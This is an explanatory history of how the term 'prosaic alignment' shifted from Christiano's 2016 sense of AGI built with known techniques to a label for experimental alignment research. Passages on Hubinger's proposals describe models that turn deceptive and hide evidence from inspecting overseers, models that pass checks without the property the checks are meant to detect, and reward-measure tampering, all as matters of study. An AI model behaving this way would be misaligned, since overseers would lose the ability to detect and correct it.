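# "Prosaic alignment" as a category label in AI safety writing

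## What Christiano meant by "prosaic AI alignment" in 2016

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced the term "prosaic AI alignment" in a blog post of 19 November 2016, which he reprinted in the online sequence *Iterated Amplification* in 2018. He meant the problem of aligning a very capable AI system that engineers have built with techniques they already know. Writers on AI safety later shortened the phrase to "prosaic alignment" and applied it to experimental work on machine learning models and to the people who do that work.

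Alignment is the task of making an AI system try to do what its operators want. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. A system that capable could pursue a wrong goal and defeat attempts to correct it. Nobody had built AGI by 2016, and alignment researchers disagreed about what they could usefully do beforehand.

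The main rival to Christiano's answer came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, says MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 and calls the agenda it then took up "highly theoretical". That agenda, agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Much of it is also called "highly reliable agent design". A typical problem is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to prove, which is known as logical uncertainty. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, explained in a 2016 talk, written up as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, that such problems don't depend on the details of the system and so arise for machine learning and for any other route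 to general-purpose reasoning.

### The definition

Christiano defined prosaic AGI as AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by improving existing learning methods in ordinary ways and running them with far more computing power. Christiano expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward, to be the most likely method for a superhuman version, because he thought other frameworks would need new ideas to get that far. He thought people could already write code that might work with enough computation and a good deal of fiddling.

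"Prosaic" therefore describes how the AGI is built, not how alignment researchers work. A mathematician who proves theorems about learning algorithms and an engineer who trains models are both working on prosaic AI alignment if the system they hope to align is a prosaic AGI. We can call this the target sense of the label. Christiano did not equate the problem with experiments. He remarked that researchers would need some good ideas before they even knew which experiments to run on two alignment proposals he found intuitively appealing.

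### Why he wanted to start there

Christiano worried that known methods could produce capable AI without making it aligned. He imagined a reinforcement learning system running an organisation without human managers and maximising its profit. The organisation might beat human firms at making widgets, and also at lobbying governments and manipulating or extorting people. Its shareholders would keep the proceeds only while they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, and nobody knew how to train the system to serve their interests rather than maximise some easily calculated number. Operators could limit their systems to stay in control, but anyone who took less care would gain an economic advantage, and even a few such operators might overtake the rest.

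Christiano answered the suggestion that researchers could deal with alignment once AGI was closer by arguing that they might already know what AGI will look like. If AGI turns out to be prosaic, then by definition building it will involve no conceptual surprises. Engineers will still learn which architecture and training tricks work, and they will have a real system to experiment on. Christiano allowed that this could make alignment researchers several times more efficient. He did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution, because the alignment proposals of the day hardly depended on the missing details.

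Christiano gave two reasons why work on prosaic alignment would be worth doing even if AGI took some other form. The first was that whatever people eventually build will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to face the difficulties those techniques create anyway. The second was that researchers make more progress by thinking about a system they can describe now, even when they are sure that at least one big idea is still missing. He thought there was "a reasonable chance", which he put above 10%, that AGI would be prosaic. As support, he pointed to the previous thirty years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding how to think.

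Christiano's conclusion that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest single focus of alignment research, even at a 10% chance, depends heavily on timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and returns diminish as more work is done. If early arrival had, for illustration, a probability of 20%, weighting it by ten would give 2, against 0.8 for late arrival, so about 70% of the value of present work would lie in the early cases. AGI is also most likely to be prosaic in those cases, since there would have been little time for anyone to discover something new. Both the 10% and the factor of ten were quick judgements that Christiano made in 2016 and presented as such.

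Christiano also considered that alignment might be easy, which would make early work a waste. If so, he answered, researchers should be able to find at least a candidate solution quickly and then move on.

### What waiting for the details could buy

The natural argument for delaying alignment work is that its methods might depend on technical details nobody knows yet. Christiano put an upper bound on how much this could matter. In the worst case, each possibility calls for a completely different approach to alignment, and nothing learned about one helps with another. Even then, knowing the details in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility.

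If p = 0.25, a researcher who starts today and bets on the most likely possibility has a one in four chance of being right. An hour of work is worth as much as an hour done with full knowledge if the bet is right, and nothing if it is wrong. Its expected value is a quarter of an informed hour, so full knowledge would make the work at most four times as valuable. If some of the work carries over between possibilities, which is likely, the advantage of waiting is smaller still. Christiano added that the details most likely to be critical are large architectural choices, and that there are not many of those, so p should not be tiny.

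A reader of the post objected that the formula should use the *least* likely possibility. If researchers divide their effort in proportion to the probabilities, a possibility with a 5% chance gets 5% of the effort, and learning that it is the true one allows a twentyfold increase. Christiano answered that he meant the first marginal unit of effort, which a sensible researcher puts on the most likely case. If one possibility has a 25% chance and fifteen others have 5% each, concentrating on the most likely one puts an expected 25% of the effort in the right place. Dividing the effort proportionally puts only 10% there (0.25² + 15 × 0.05² = 0.10), so advance knowledge would then increase the correctly placed effort tenfold. As the reader pointed out, a whole field may still prefer to spread its effort as insurance against a wrong guess. Christiano conceded that an individual who guesses wrong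 can end up with radically less impact than they would have had with advance knowledge.

The fourfold ceiling therefore limits an average, for a small amount of early work. It also depends on researchers being able to list the possibilities. For prosaic AGI they more or less can, because the definition excludes unknown unknowns. Someone who thinks the decisive facts about intelligence are still undiscovered has no such list and will find the ceiling irrelevant.

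### The objection from MIRI

According to Christiano, several people at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought the most likely way to get an aligned AI was to first understand intelligence much more deeply, and that humanity would be in deep trouble if AGI came before that understanding.

Christiano first answered that nobody could justify much confidence that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned. Showing that a problem is unsolvable means ruling out every possible solution, much as showing that a computer system cannot be compromised means ruling out every possible attack. He knew of no argument for infeasibility that was anywhere near that rigorous. He then argued that the research would be worthwhile even if the pessimists were right. Proof that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned would mean that researchers could not build it first and work out how to align it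 later, and that avoiding catastrophe would depend on people coordinating to hold back. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of this kind before they would consider another approach to building AI or talk seriously about such coordination.

MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to a post on why its researchers and Christiano, by then at OpenAI, were pursuing different directions, and to a follow-up in which Taylor explained the motivation for agent design research. Taylor distinguished reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning inside parts they do not. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, understood its tree search and training procedure, but did not understand at the same level what the trained network had learned to do when it judged a move. The fear, as Taylor reconstructed it, is that the first AI systems powerful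 enough to be decisive will be good at planning towards consequences, that on the default path of AI development this planning will happen in the opaque parts, and that planning that emerges there will probably have a more or less random goal.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, corrected the reconstruction on a point that matters for the meaning of "prosaic". Soares thought that good planning towards goals has a simple core, and that people who understand it will be better placed to build AGI in which the planning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". But Soares did not think that anyone *needed* this understanding to build a highly capable system, and would have been "less worried by a decent margin" if they did. MIRI thus saw a danger that engineers might well build AGI without any deep theory. Its pessimism did not rest on doubting that prosaic AGI was possible,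 and the parties differed over whether anyone could align it.

Taylor also applied Christiano's point about rigour to Christiano's own approach. Christiano hoped to convert whatever AI technology proved most effective into an equally powerful aligned version. This would have to work for every technology that might prove most effective, whereas MIRI had to find only one good design. Taylor still thought Christiano's approach was worth pursuing, because a clearly stated obstruction would be useful to know, and suggested pursuing other approaches alongside it.

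Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, compared the two programmes in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). The organisation had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for MIRI's agent design work. Dewey instead used a simpler case, that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. Dewey gave the work about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI if it matured and little other alignment research took place. Dewey lowered the figure to about 10% after accounting for the alternatives, especially approaches like Christiano's, in which a system learns to reason from human examples and feedback.

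Soares commented on the essay that the mistakes to worry about are those that look small early in a design. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find flaws in it. Christiano thought his proposals were easier to criticise than MIRI's because he had reached the stage of writing code, and that the reliability problems critics found in them would also arise in MIRI's programme. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described agent design as one of the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

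### MIRI's own machine learning agenda

MIRI also planned to work on machine learning before Christiano's post appeared. On 4 May 2016, half a year earlier, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of its time on aligning advanced machine learning systems, while the other half kept to the existing agenda. Taylor led the new work and said in the talk that it assumed future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of present machine learning, AGI might come within a couple of decades, and it was worth studying how to build AGI that carries out particular large tasks. Taylor was not confident of all these assumptions but thought them plausible enough to deserve attention. The first two are close to Christiano's case for prosaic AGI, though the word "prosaic" was not yet in use.

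*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, sets out an agenda of eight topics, some of which came out of conversations with Christiano. One is how to train a system so that its overseer can accurately judge what it has done. Another is how to make a classifier notice that its training examples do not settle a new case. Taylor approached this second problem through a mathematical framework called "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the learner must either give an answer within a fixed margin of the truth or say that it does not know, and fails if it gives a single bad answer. Theorists had shown that a learner can succeed with high probability, without saying "I don't know" too often, when the set of hypotheses is small or simple enough and contains the true one. Taylor was looking for guarantees that would hold even when the system's starting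 assumptions are partly wrong.

This research aims to align AGI that resembles known machine learning, so it belongs to prosaic AI alignment in the target sense. Researchers at MIRI did it largely with definitions and proofs, and Yudkowsky was a co-author. Taylor and colleagues contrasted their agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper co-authored by Christiano that emphasizes "empirical study" of safety problems in modern machine learning systems.

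## How the Alignment Newsletter and Hubinger's overview carried the idea, 2018-2020

In November 2018 Christiano republished "Prosaic AI alignment" on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment researchers launched that year. The post was part of his sequence on iterated amplification, a proposal to train an AI in repeated rounds under the oversight of a human who has copies of that AI as assistants. It came last of the four posts in the opening part, "Problem statement". The sequence therefore presented prosaic AI alignment as the problem Christiano hoped iterated amplification would solve.

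### Shah's newsletter and its categories

Rohin Shah summarised the post soon afterwards in issue 34 of the Alignment Newsletter. Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, had started the newsletter that year to summarise alignment research each week and give opinions on it. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry, it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022.

Shah's summary kept to the target sense and highlighted Christiano's point that people could already write code that might become AGI, but none that would plausibly become an *aligned* AGI. Shah mentioned two candidate approaches, neither of which had reached that stage. One was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, and the other was having a system follow instructions in ordinary language. In his one-sentence opinion, Shah said he had little to add "except that I agree with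 this post quite strongly".

The issue has no "prosaic" category. Shah filed the post under "Iterated amplification sequence", part of a larger section called "Technical AI alignment". The issue's lead item was a DeepMind research plan by Jan Leike for recursive reward modelling, in which human evaluations teach a system what to aim for and simpler AI agents help people evaluate harder tasks. To judge a fantasy novel, a person could rely on agents that summarise the plot and assess the prose. This is prosaic AI alignment in the sense discussed here, but Shah did not call it that and compared it with iterated amplification. He also covered MIRI's 2018 research update. He supported MIRI's effort to clear up basic confusions about intelligence, but was either less optimistic than MIRI that it could succeed or more optimistic about managing with existing concepts, "probably both".

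There is little sign in later issues that the word became a category. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) lists issues 1 to 173, and none of their titles contains "prosaic". One of them, "The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3 and other large models", describes the kind of work that people would later call prosaic alignment. Titles are only a rough guide, since a summary inside an issue can use the word even when the title doesn't, as in issue 34. Issue 165 still had the division "Technical AI alignment", with the heading "Learning human intent" under it.

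Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* offers a better test, because he had to organize a whole field. He chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300. His headings name problems and techniques, such as "Value learning", "Robustness", "Interpretability", "Impact regularization" and "Decision theory". Iterated amplification and debate come under "Scaling to superhuman abilities". The review's opening summary does not use "prosaic", and no heading distinguishes AGI built with known techniques from other kinds of AGI. Shah wrote that "AI safety work is hard to cluster" and that he had paid more attention to the connections between topics than to the hierarchy.

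### Shah's 2019 estimate

Shah estimated the chance of prosaic AGI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview of 6 August 2019. He gave "something like 30, 40%" as the probability that people would develop AGI within two decades using "current-ish techniques". By these he meant deep learning and gradient descent (adjusting a network's parameters step by step to improve its performance), perhaps with reinforcement learning, and a lot of computing power. He saw no sharp boundary around the category, but AGI would fall within it if people looking back found no moment when machine learning "just totally did a U-turn".

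In the conversation, Shah gave a 30–40% chance that AGI would arrive within twenty years and come from roughly current methods. The written summary that AI Impacts put above the transcript is easy to misread because it lists a chance of about 50% for AGI within two decades, followed by a 30–40% chance that AGI will come through essentially current techniques. Someone who took the second figure as a share of the first would calculate a joint probability of only 15–20%. If the 50% covers AGI by any route, current techniques account for 60–80% of it.

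Shah was unsure of these numbers. When an interviewer pointed out that his account assumed enough growth in computing power, he agreed, said he had no good reasons to expect that growth, and wondered whether he should lower his figures. His figures also can't be compared directly with Christiano's 2016 estimate of "above 10%", which had no twenty-year limit.

An interviewer, Robert Long, brought up the label when he described the subject as "current technique AGI, prosaic AI I guess people call it?" So the word was familiar enough by 2019 to come up in conversation, and Long still used it to describe the AI rather than a style of research.

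### Hubinger's eleven proposals

Christiano had offered one scheme for aligning prosaic AGI. In May 2020, Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* compared several ways to do so "under the current machine learning paradigm" (Hubinger, 2020). Hubinger had done theoretical research with Christiano at OpenAI before becoming a research fellow at MIRI.

That limit does nearly the same work as Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI. Hubinger made it explicit by listing three ways of reducing the danger from AI that he left out:

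- finding a fundamentally different approach to AI that makes safety easier
- using some technology other than advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage
- getting the world to agree not to build advanced AI, for example by showing persuasively that any such system is likely to be unsafe

The first exclusion covers the route that several people at MIRI preferred.

Hubinger put four questions to every proposal. The **outer alignment** question is whether we would like a model that was actually trying to optimise its training objective. The **inner alignment** question is how training can guarantee that the resulting model is trying to achieve that objective. In a podcast, Hubinger illustrated the gap with a model trained to solve mazes. Training selects models that reach the end of the training mazes, but such a model could be pursuing a different goal that leads there in those mazes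 and elsewhere in new ones.

The other two questions are about whether anyone would use the result. **Training competitiveness** is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. **Performance competitiveness** is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want AGI to do. Hubinger included these questions because a proposal to do nothing is safe in itself but leaves the world as dangerous as before.

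Hubinger's first question assumes an ideal case. He explained to a reader that he meant outer alignment "at optimum", where training has reduced the model's error on the objective as far as possible. Shah objected, in a draft summary for the newsletter, that optimal behaviour in the real world can be strange in ways that may not matter in practice. For any measure of error, the best policy is arguably to tamper with the measure so that it always reads zero. On that view, a proposal could fail the first test and still be safe to use.

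### One proposal through the four tests

Hubinger's second proposal, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, is a version of Christiano's scheme. Let M be a model that answers questions and H a human. Amp(M), the "amplified" model, is H answering a question with M available to consult. To decide whether a bridge design is sound, for example, H might ask M about the loads and the materials separately, then combine the answers. Engineers train M to imitate Amp(M)'s answers. H can then give better answers by consulting the improved M, and the engineers train M to imitate those. Each time the target of imitation changes, Amp(M) also inspects M for signs of deception or catastrophic behaviour, using tools that reveal M's internal workings and inputs designed to make it fail.

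To judge outer alignment, Hubinger asked where this process would end up with unlimited data, model size and training time. M would then match Amp(M) exactly, producing what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answering a question can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on in an enormous tree. The proposal is outer aligned if this tree is aligned. Hubinger saw some hope because the tree contains only humans and its designers can influence what they do. But the people in it might still carry out a harmful policy together, by accident or on purpose.

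Inner alignment depends on the inspections, which must be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears, because a model that has become deceptive may hide the evidence. Hubinger suggested that the overseer might do better to check for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model picks its answer by a fixed standard, for example closeness to what HCH would say, without considering the answer's consequences.

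The overseer is always at least as strong as the target that M is learning to imitate. This doesn't guarantee success, because M may become stronger than its target by finding a more compact way to do the same thinking. Hubinger thought M had to do this for the training to be competitive. Even a weaker model might also hide from a stronger overseer.

A reader of the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* raised a further difficulty. The current model might realise that its goals differ from the human's and decide to conceal this. If the human then asks the previous model to help inspect it, the previous model may learn the same thing about itself and also decide to conceal it. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem. He said the overseer would have to detect a model that *would* become deceptive once it understood its situation, which could be quite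 difficult, and again suggested checking for myopia.

On training competitiveness, Hubinger thought that imitating human language would probably be efficient enough for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. The proposal would then be competitive if the main economic uses of AGI are cognitive. It could still fail if the trained models are too opaque to ever pass inspection.

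Performance competitiveness also depends on HCH, the imaginary tree of people. The tree should be able to solve whatever we want AGI to solve if people can always break a hard task into easier parts, but the proposal falls short on any task that needs a flash of insight no tree of humans can reproduce. The proposal's safety in principle and its usefulness therefore both depend on how the tree would behave, which nobody could observe.

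### A class of proposals to compare

Hubinger assesses every proposal with the same questions, so readers can see what each component contributes. His third proposal keeps imitative amplification but replaces the periodic inspections with relaxed adversarial training, in which engineers continuously train M to lower the probability of catastrophe as judged by Amp(M). The process still tends towards HCH, so the answers on outer alignment and performance stay the same, but the answer on inner alignment changes. Continuous training might steer the model away from deception before it begins, but it might also teach the model to pass the check without having the property the check is meant to detect.

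The fourth proposal trains M to maximise Amp(M)'s approval instead of imitating Amp(M). People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one, so this could make training more efficient and the system more capable. But it weakens the case for outer alignment, because the limiting tree contains models optimising for their judges' approval, and their behaviour is much harder to guarantee.

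In a draft summary, Shah noted that seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive method for getting a good objective, such as amplification or debate, with a technique for making the model robust. Two others combine a non-recursive method with a robustness technique. The remaining two avoid building a general-purpose agent. In "microscope AI", people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves. "STEM AI" confines a system to science, engineering and mathematics and keeps it from modelling humans.

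Readers also came to treat Christiano's problem as a set of options they could rank, extend and combine. One graded all eleven proposals on two criteria of their own, roughly how powerful the system would be and how much they would trust it. Another wanted an annual list to show AI developers when asking which proposal they planned to use.

Hubinger ran no experiments for this comparison, but he cited other people's, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, as examples of the kind of training he had in mind. In most of his verdicts, he says what would have to be true for a proposal to work. The firmest result in the overview is a theorem about debate, in which two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Beth Barnes and Christiano had reported that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited computing power of the answer to any problem in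 NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Hubinger added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage might be very small.

### Where Hubinger used the word

Hubinger's overview covers almost exactly the ground that Christiano had marked out, but the word "prosaic" does not appear in the paper or its references, and it seems to be absent from the body and notes of the forum post. Hubinger used it in a comment below the post. When a reader asked which open problems would be most worth working on, Hubinger answered that the community had not yet explored "the full space of possible prosaic AI alignment approaches".

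He made the connection more explicit in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Hubinger placed his work within "what Paul calls prosaic AI alignment" and described the overview as a comparison of possible paths to prosaic AGI. He expected some surprises in AI development, but thought scaled-up versions of current systems were the best place to start because nobody could say what those surprises would be. He agreed with many colleagues at MIRI that inner alignment was the main obstacle to aligning such systems, but was more optimistic than they were about solving it.

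Both remarks keep the target sense. In the comment's phrase "prosaic AI alignment approaches", "prosaic" still describes the AI, as it did for Christiano, though a reader could easily think it describes the approaches. Hubinger did not mean that the approaches were experimental. In the same comment he recommended developing new proposals and improving the tools for understanding models, then pointed readers who wanted "concrete ML experiments" to other posts he had written.

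## How the label came to mean experimental research and its researchers

If engineers are going to build AGI with methods they already use, as Christiano's definition supposes, then researchers already have early versions of it on which to test ideas for aligning it. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, makes this connection in its entry *What is prosaic alignment?* The entry defines prosaic AI alignment as an approach that assumes present techniques, scaled far enough, will produce AGI. "Because of this assumption", it says, the research is "often relatively concrete and empirical" and tries out proposed techniques on existing systems.

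Christiano used "prosaic AI alignment" to name a problem, but the entry uses the term for an approach that still rests on an assumption about AGI. The word "often" means that experiments are typical of the approach but not required by the definition. The entry's examples are debate, imitating humans, preference learning, and iterated distillation and amplification (a fuller name for Christiano's scheme). Hubinger had analysed debate and amplification at length without running an experiment. But a reader who remembers the second half of the definition and forgets the "often" will take "prosaic alignment" in the method sense, to mean experimental alignment research on machine learning models and, by extension, the people who do it.

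The step also assumes that AGI's failures will show up in some form in weaker systems built the same way. Christiano's definition covers how engineers build AGI and leaves that question open. Deception, for example, might not show up in weaker systems, since, as Hubinger noted, a model may become deceptive only once it understands its situation. Someone can therefore expect AGI to be prosaic and still doubt that today's experiments will help much. Researchers can also experiment on today's models without any opinion about how people will build AGI.

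### The argument of November 2021

In November 2021, readers of the Alignment Forum and LessWrong argued at length about *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a partly redacted transcript of a September chat between Yudkowsky and anonymous invitees. Yudkowsky thought the situation looked "incredibly grim", mainly for technical reasons. He expected that once one group could build AGI, another would follow within three months to two years, which he thought was too little time to align a system powerful enough to stop the second group. He also dismissed a large body of alignment work as "mostly fake or pointless or predictable".

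Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied with a self-described rant. Shimi objected that Yudkowsky and MIRI wrote off nearly everyone's work without explaining what was wrong with it. Newcomers then concluded that they had to master advanced mathematics before they could contribute, and Shimi had mentored three people who believed this. Shimi wanted MIRI's core team to try solving alignment with neural networks.

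Another commenter pointed out that much of this depended on whether prosaic alignment could work at all. Shimi agreed but called that debate one-sided. Shimi said that only Yudkowsky and some core MIRI people thought prosaic alignment was impossible, and that every other researcher Shimi knew, including Hubinger at MIRI, thought it was possible, even if very hard. Shimi also repeated Christiano's point from 2016 that nobody had made a good case for impossibility. As an analogy, Shimi imagined the founders of cancer research deciding that no experiment on cells could ever lead to a cure and that only a very advanced mathematical model would do, then announcing that cancer is incurable when the model proves too difficult.

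A commenter replied that Shimi was conflating the difficulty of the alignment problem with the power of prosaic alignment techniques. The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about the difficulty of the problem, and changed the analogy to reflect this. In the new version, Yudkowsky is worried about ageing, and many people say they agree with him but then propose to cure cancer "using prosaic radiotherapy techniques". He tells them that their work, whatever its merits, does not address ageing, which will kill everyone unless there is a major theoretical breakthrough.

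Christiano applied "prosaic" to the AI, but the commenter's analogy applies it to the treatment. The analogy also depends on prosaic researchers working on an easier problem than Yudkowsky's, which is not true of the target sense, since Christiano was trying to align AGI. Shimi noticed the mismatch and replied that Christiano and Hubinger were going for the core problems while "anchoring a lot of their thinking in current ML technologies". Shimi could not see how prosaic alignment failed to address the problem, and wondered whether people disagreed about how large the category was. The reply was that everybody agreed Christiano was working on foundational problems, and that it was odd to criticise Yudkowsky by citing the work of MIRI's own employees.

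The same commenter distrusted the appeal to a majority, arguing that one could also call the debate over whether alignment is a problem one-sided, because 95% of machine learning researchers think it is no problem or an easy one. Another reader corrected that figure by citing a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents called alignment an important problem and 33% thought it harder than most problems in the field. Shimi answered that most of those researchers had hardly thought about the question, whereas the people who disagreed with Yudkowsky about prosaic alignment had thought about it long and hard.

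Others objected to the word "impossible". One commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that alignment of prosaic AI was almost certainly not going to happen "because humans are bad at things". Another had deliberately written "doomed" instead, saying that whether alignment is doomed depends on both how hard the problem is and how likely people are to solve it before somebody builds AGI. This account fits the transcript better than Shimi's wording, because Yudkowsky's argument there relies on a deadline of at most two years. It also weakens Shimi's demand for proof, since one can think a project will probably run out of time without showing that nobody could ever complete it.

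### "Prosaic" and "dumb"

Elsewhere in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a reader argued that if superintelligence turns out to be roughly "multimodal GPT-17 plus reinforcement learning", it is exceptionally important to understand how systems on the scale of GPT-3 work. GPT-3 was a leading language model at the time, and GPT-17 is a hypothetical successor. The reader added that if superintelligence never arrives, prosaic alignment is the only kind of alignment there is.

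Another commenter could not see why that would follow from the original definition. In this commenter's understanding, Christiano's whole research programme aimed at prosaic alignment for superintelligence, and "'Prosaic' was never meant to imply 'dumb'", because Christiano expected current techniques to scale to very high levels of capability. The first reader replied that the techniques needed to align GPT-17 with reinforcement learning would probably also work on GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, and that people can align systems that are not superintelligent.

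That may well be right, but someone who experiments on GPT-3 needs the converse, that techniques that work on the small system will keep working on the large one. A method could pass every test on GPT-3 and fail on GPT-17, for instance because it relies on people being able to check the model's answers. The exchange also shows how much the word's meaning had changed in five years. One person used it for a route to superintelligence, while the other also used it for alignment in a world where superintelligence never comes.

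### A label for people

By 2021 forum writers also used the phrase for a group of researchers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who defended Yudkowsky's side of the argument, said that some people who often discussed prosaic alignment had never read the sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays setting out his way of thinking. Wentworth considered them the closest thing to an explanation of why MIRI was not excited about prosaic alignment. Shimi remembered them as a defence of the alignment problem, with little criticism of prosaic AGI, a term Christiano coined only years later. Wentworth agreed that they did not criticise it directly, but pointed to the habits of thought behind the pessimism, such as Yudkowsky's warning that any black box could contain a trap.

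Shimi then asked whether the two of them had the same people in mind. Shimi's own category consisted mostly of:

- people who posted on the Alignment Forum
- people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which are AI companies, and at EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies open language models
- people at Redwood Research, a new organisation for alignment experiments
- people at two university centres, CHAI at Berkeley and FHI at Oxford

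Shimi expected most of them to have read the sequences. Wentworth guessed, with low confidence, that at least a quarter and probably more than half had not.

Both listed workplaces to show who belonged, rather than asking what kind of AGI a person expected. A commenter on *Alignment versus AI Alignment*, another LessWrong post, used the label in the same way, describing themselves as "someone working on prosaic alignment strategies".

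The work Shimi admired was more varied than readers might guess from the list of workplaces. When Ben Pace, another commenter, asked for a positive case that work on prosaic alignment leads to success, Shimi named five promising lines of research. One was Wentworth's own work on whether neural networks form the same abstractions as people, which started from a mathematical formalism. Hubinger was looking for properties that developers could check during training to rule out deception, and Christiano was working on getting a model to report useful information instead of what a human would expect to hear. EleutherAI researchers were studying language models as simulators, and Stuart Armstrong was studying what happens when the concepts an AI relies on stop fitting its situation.

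Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked him to publicise Wentworth's post, that MIRI helped to pay for Armstrong's research, and that Hubinger worked at MIRI. Yudkowsky had also named Christiano and Armstrong among the few people doing unusually good work. Bensinger concluded that the two sides might not disagree much about which research was relatively good. Yudkowsky complained that none of it, including MIRI's, had made much difference given the size of the task. Since Bensinger could mostly endorse the five examples, they are poor evidence for a divide between prosaic researchers and MIRI.

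Shimi later apologised for the tone of the rant and for reading "fake" as an accusation of pretence. Shimi had also added a note asking readers to put "I feel like..." before the rant's judgements. The thread is therefore better evidence of how people used the label than of what MIRI believed.

### What experiments can teach

Shah joined the thread to explain how MIRI looked from outside. Most of its public research was on decision theory and logic. The machine learning agenda that Taylor had led had lost priority, and the people working on it had left. Yudkowsky often described machine learning work as a dead end, and his few positive remarks about experiments included one about Redwood, whose founders had close ties to MIRI. Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi's comments but was not surprised that someone could honestly believe them. One member of the old machine learning group replied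 that they had left for personal reasons, not as a criticism of MIRI.

This history may help to explain why the method sense caught on. In 2016 MIRI had people proving theorems about advanced machine learning systems, so the subject of a person's research did not show which camp they were in. Once that group had gone, most of the visible work on machine learning systems came from other organisations. But MIRI was interested in experiments too. A commenter from MIRI said the institute had been eager to run software experiments whenever they could test something important, and that its undisclosed research since 2017 had relied heavily on them. Yudkowsky said in the transcript that he had "a few stupid ideas" to investigate in machine learning, if he could find a closed project full of trustworthy people.

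A commenter gave a more careful account of the dispute and offered to bet on it. The commenter predicted that a typical MIRI researcher would find almost any experimental result less informative about alignment than the commenter did, usually so much less that the researcher would not think the experiment worth doing. The two would roughly agree on a small number of results, and a few would interest MIRI more. The commenter thought the disagreement was mainly about "what we can learn from experiments", and that MIRI would therefore have researchers spend much more of their time thinking.

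The step from prosaic AGI to experiments is missing this premise. Another participant thought Redwood's work might help explain small parts of the real problem, such as what a model learns when its developers try to teach it nonviolence. But they thought nothing analogous to the whole problem would appear "until you are just about ready to die". In another comment, Vaniver compared some alignment efforts to building a bridge to the moon. Better metallurgy would allow a taller tower, which would look like progress, but the moon moves relative to the Earth, so no single object could connect them, however strong the metal.

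The analogy works only if the obstacle is obvious from the ground, as it is obvious to everyone that the moon moves. The two sides were arguing about whether alignment has a comparable obstacle that work on present systems cannot reach, and an analogy cannot settle that.

### Is interpretability prosaic?

The label carried a harsher judgement by December 2024, when Wentworth published a postmortem of the alignment field. One commenter complained that the alignment work attracting the most attention was bad, and that prosaic alignment "as a category" was making no progress on the hard problems, directly or indirectly. The commenter judged work by whether it was general enough to stay relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, when several other things would have changed unpredictably.

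A second participant replied that people are bad at applying this test in advance. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, and it was unclear at the time whether a model that wrote passable articles about unicorns was a step towards AGI or a curiosity. A paper on how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it appeared. The second participant thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, was in a similar position, and called it something "within prosaic alignment" that might generalise.

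The critic largely agreed about interpretability, and thought it might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. But the critic did not usually count it as prosaic alignment because it was "quite different in terms of culture and mindset". The second participant did not care to argue about the classification and proposed four more kinds of work that might pay off:

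- **Model organisms:** researchers try to produce a feared failure, such as deception, in a model with as little prompting as possible, to see which assumptions it depends on.
- **The science of generalisation:** they ask why neural networks sometimes carry what they have learned over to new cases and sometimes do not.
- **Goodhart robustness:** they try to build learned measures of reward that remain accurate when a system optimises hard against them.
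- **Scalable oversight:** they look for ways to repair schemes such as debate, and test whether people can get good work out of human experts who do not share their aims.

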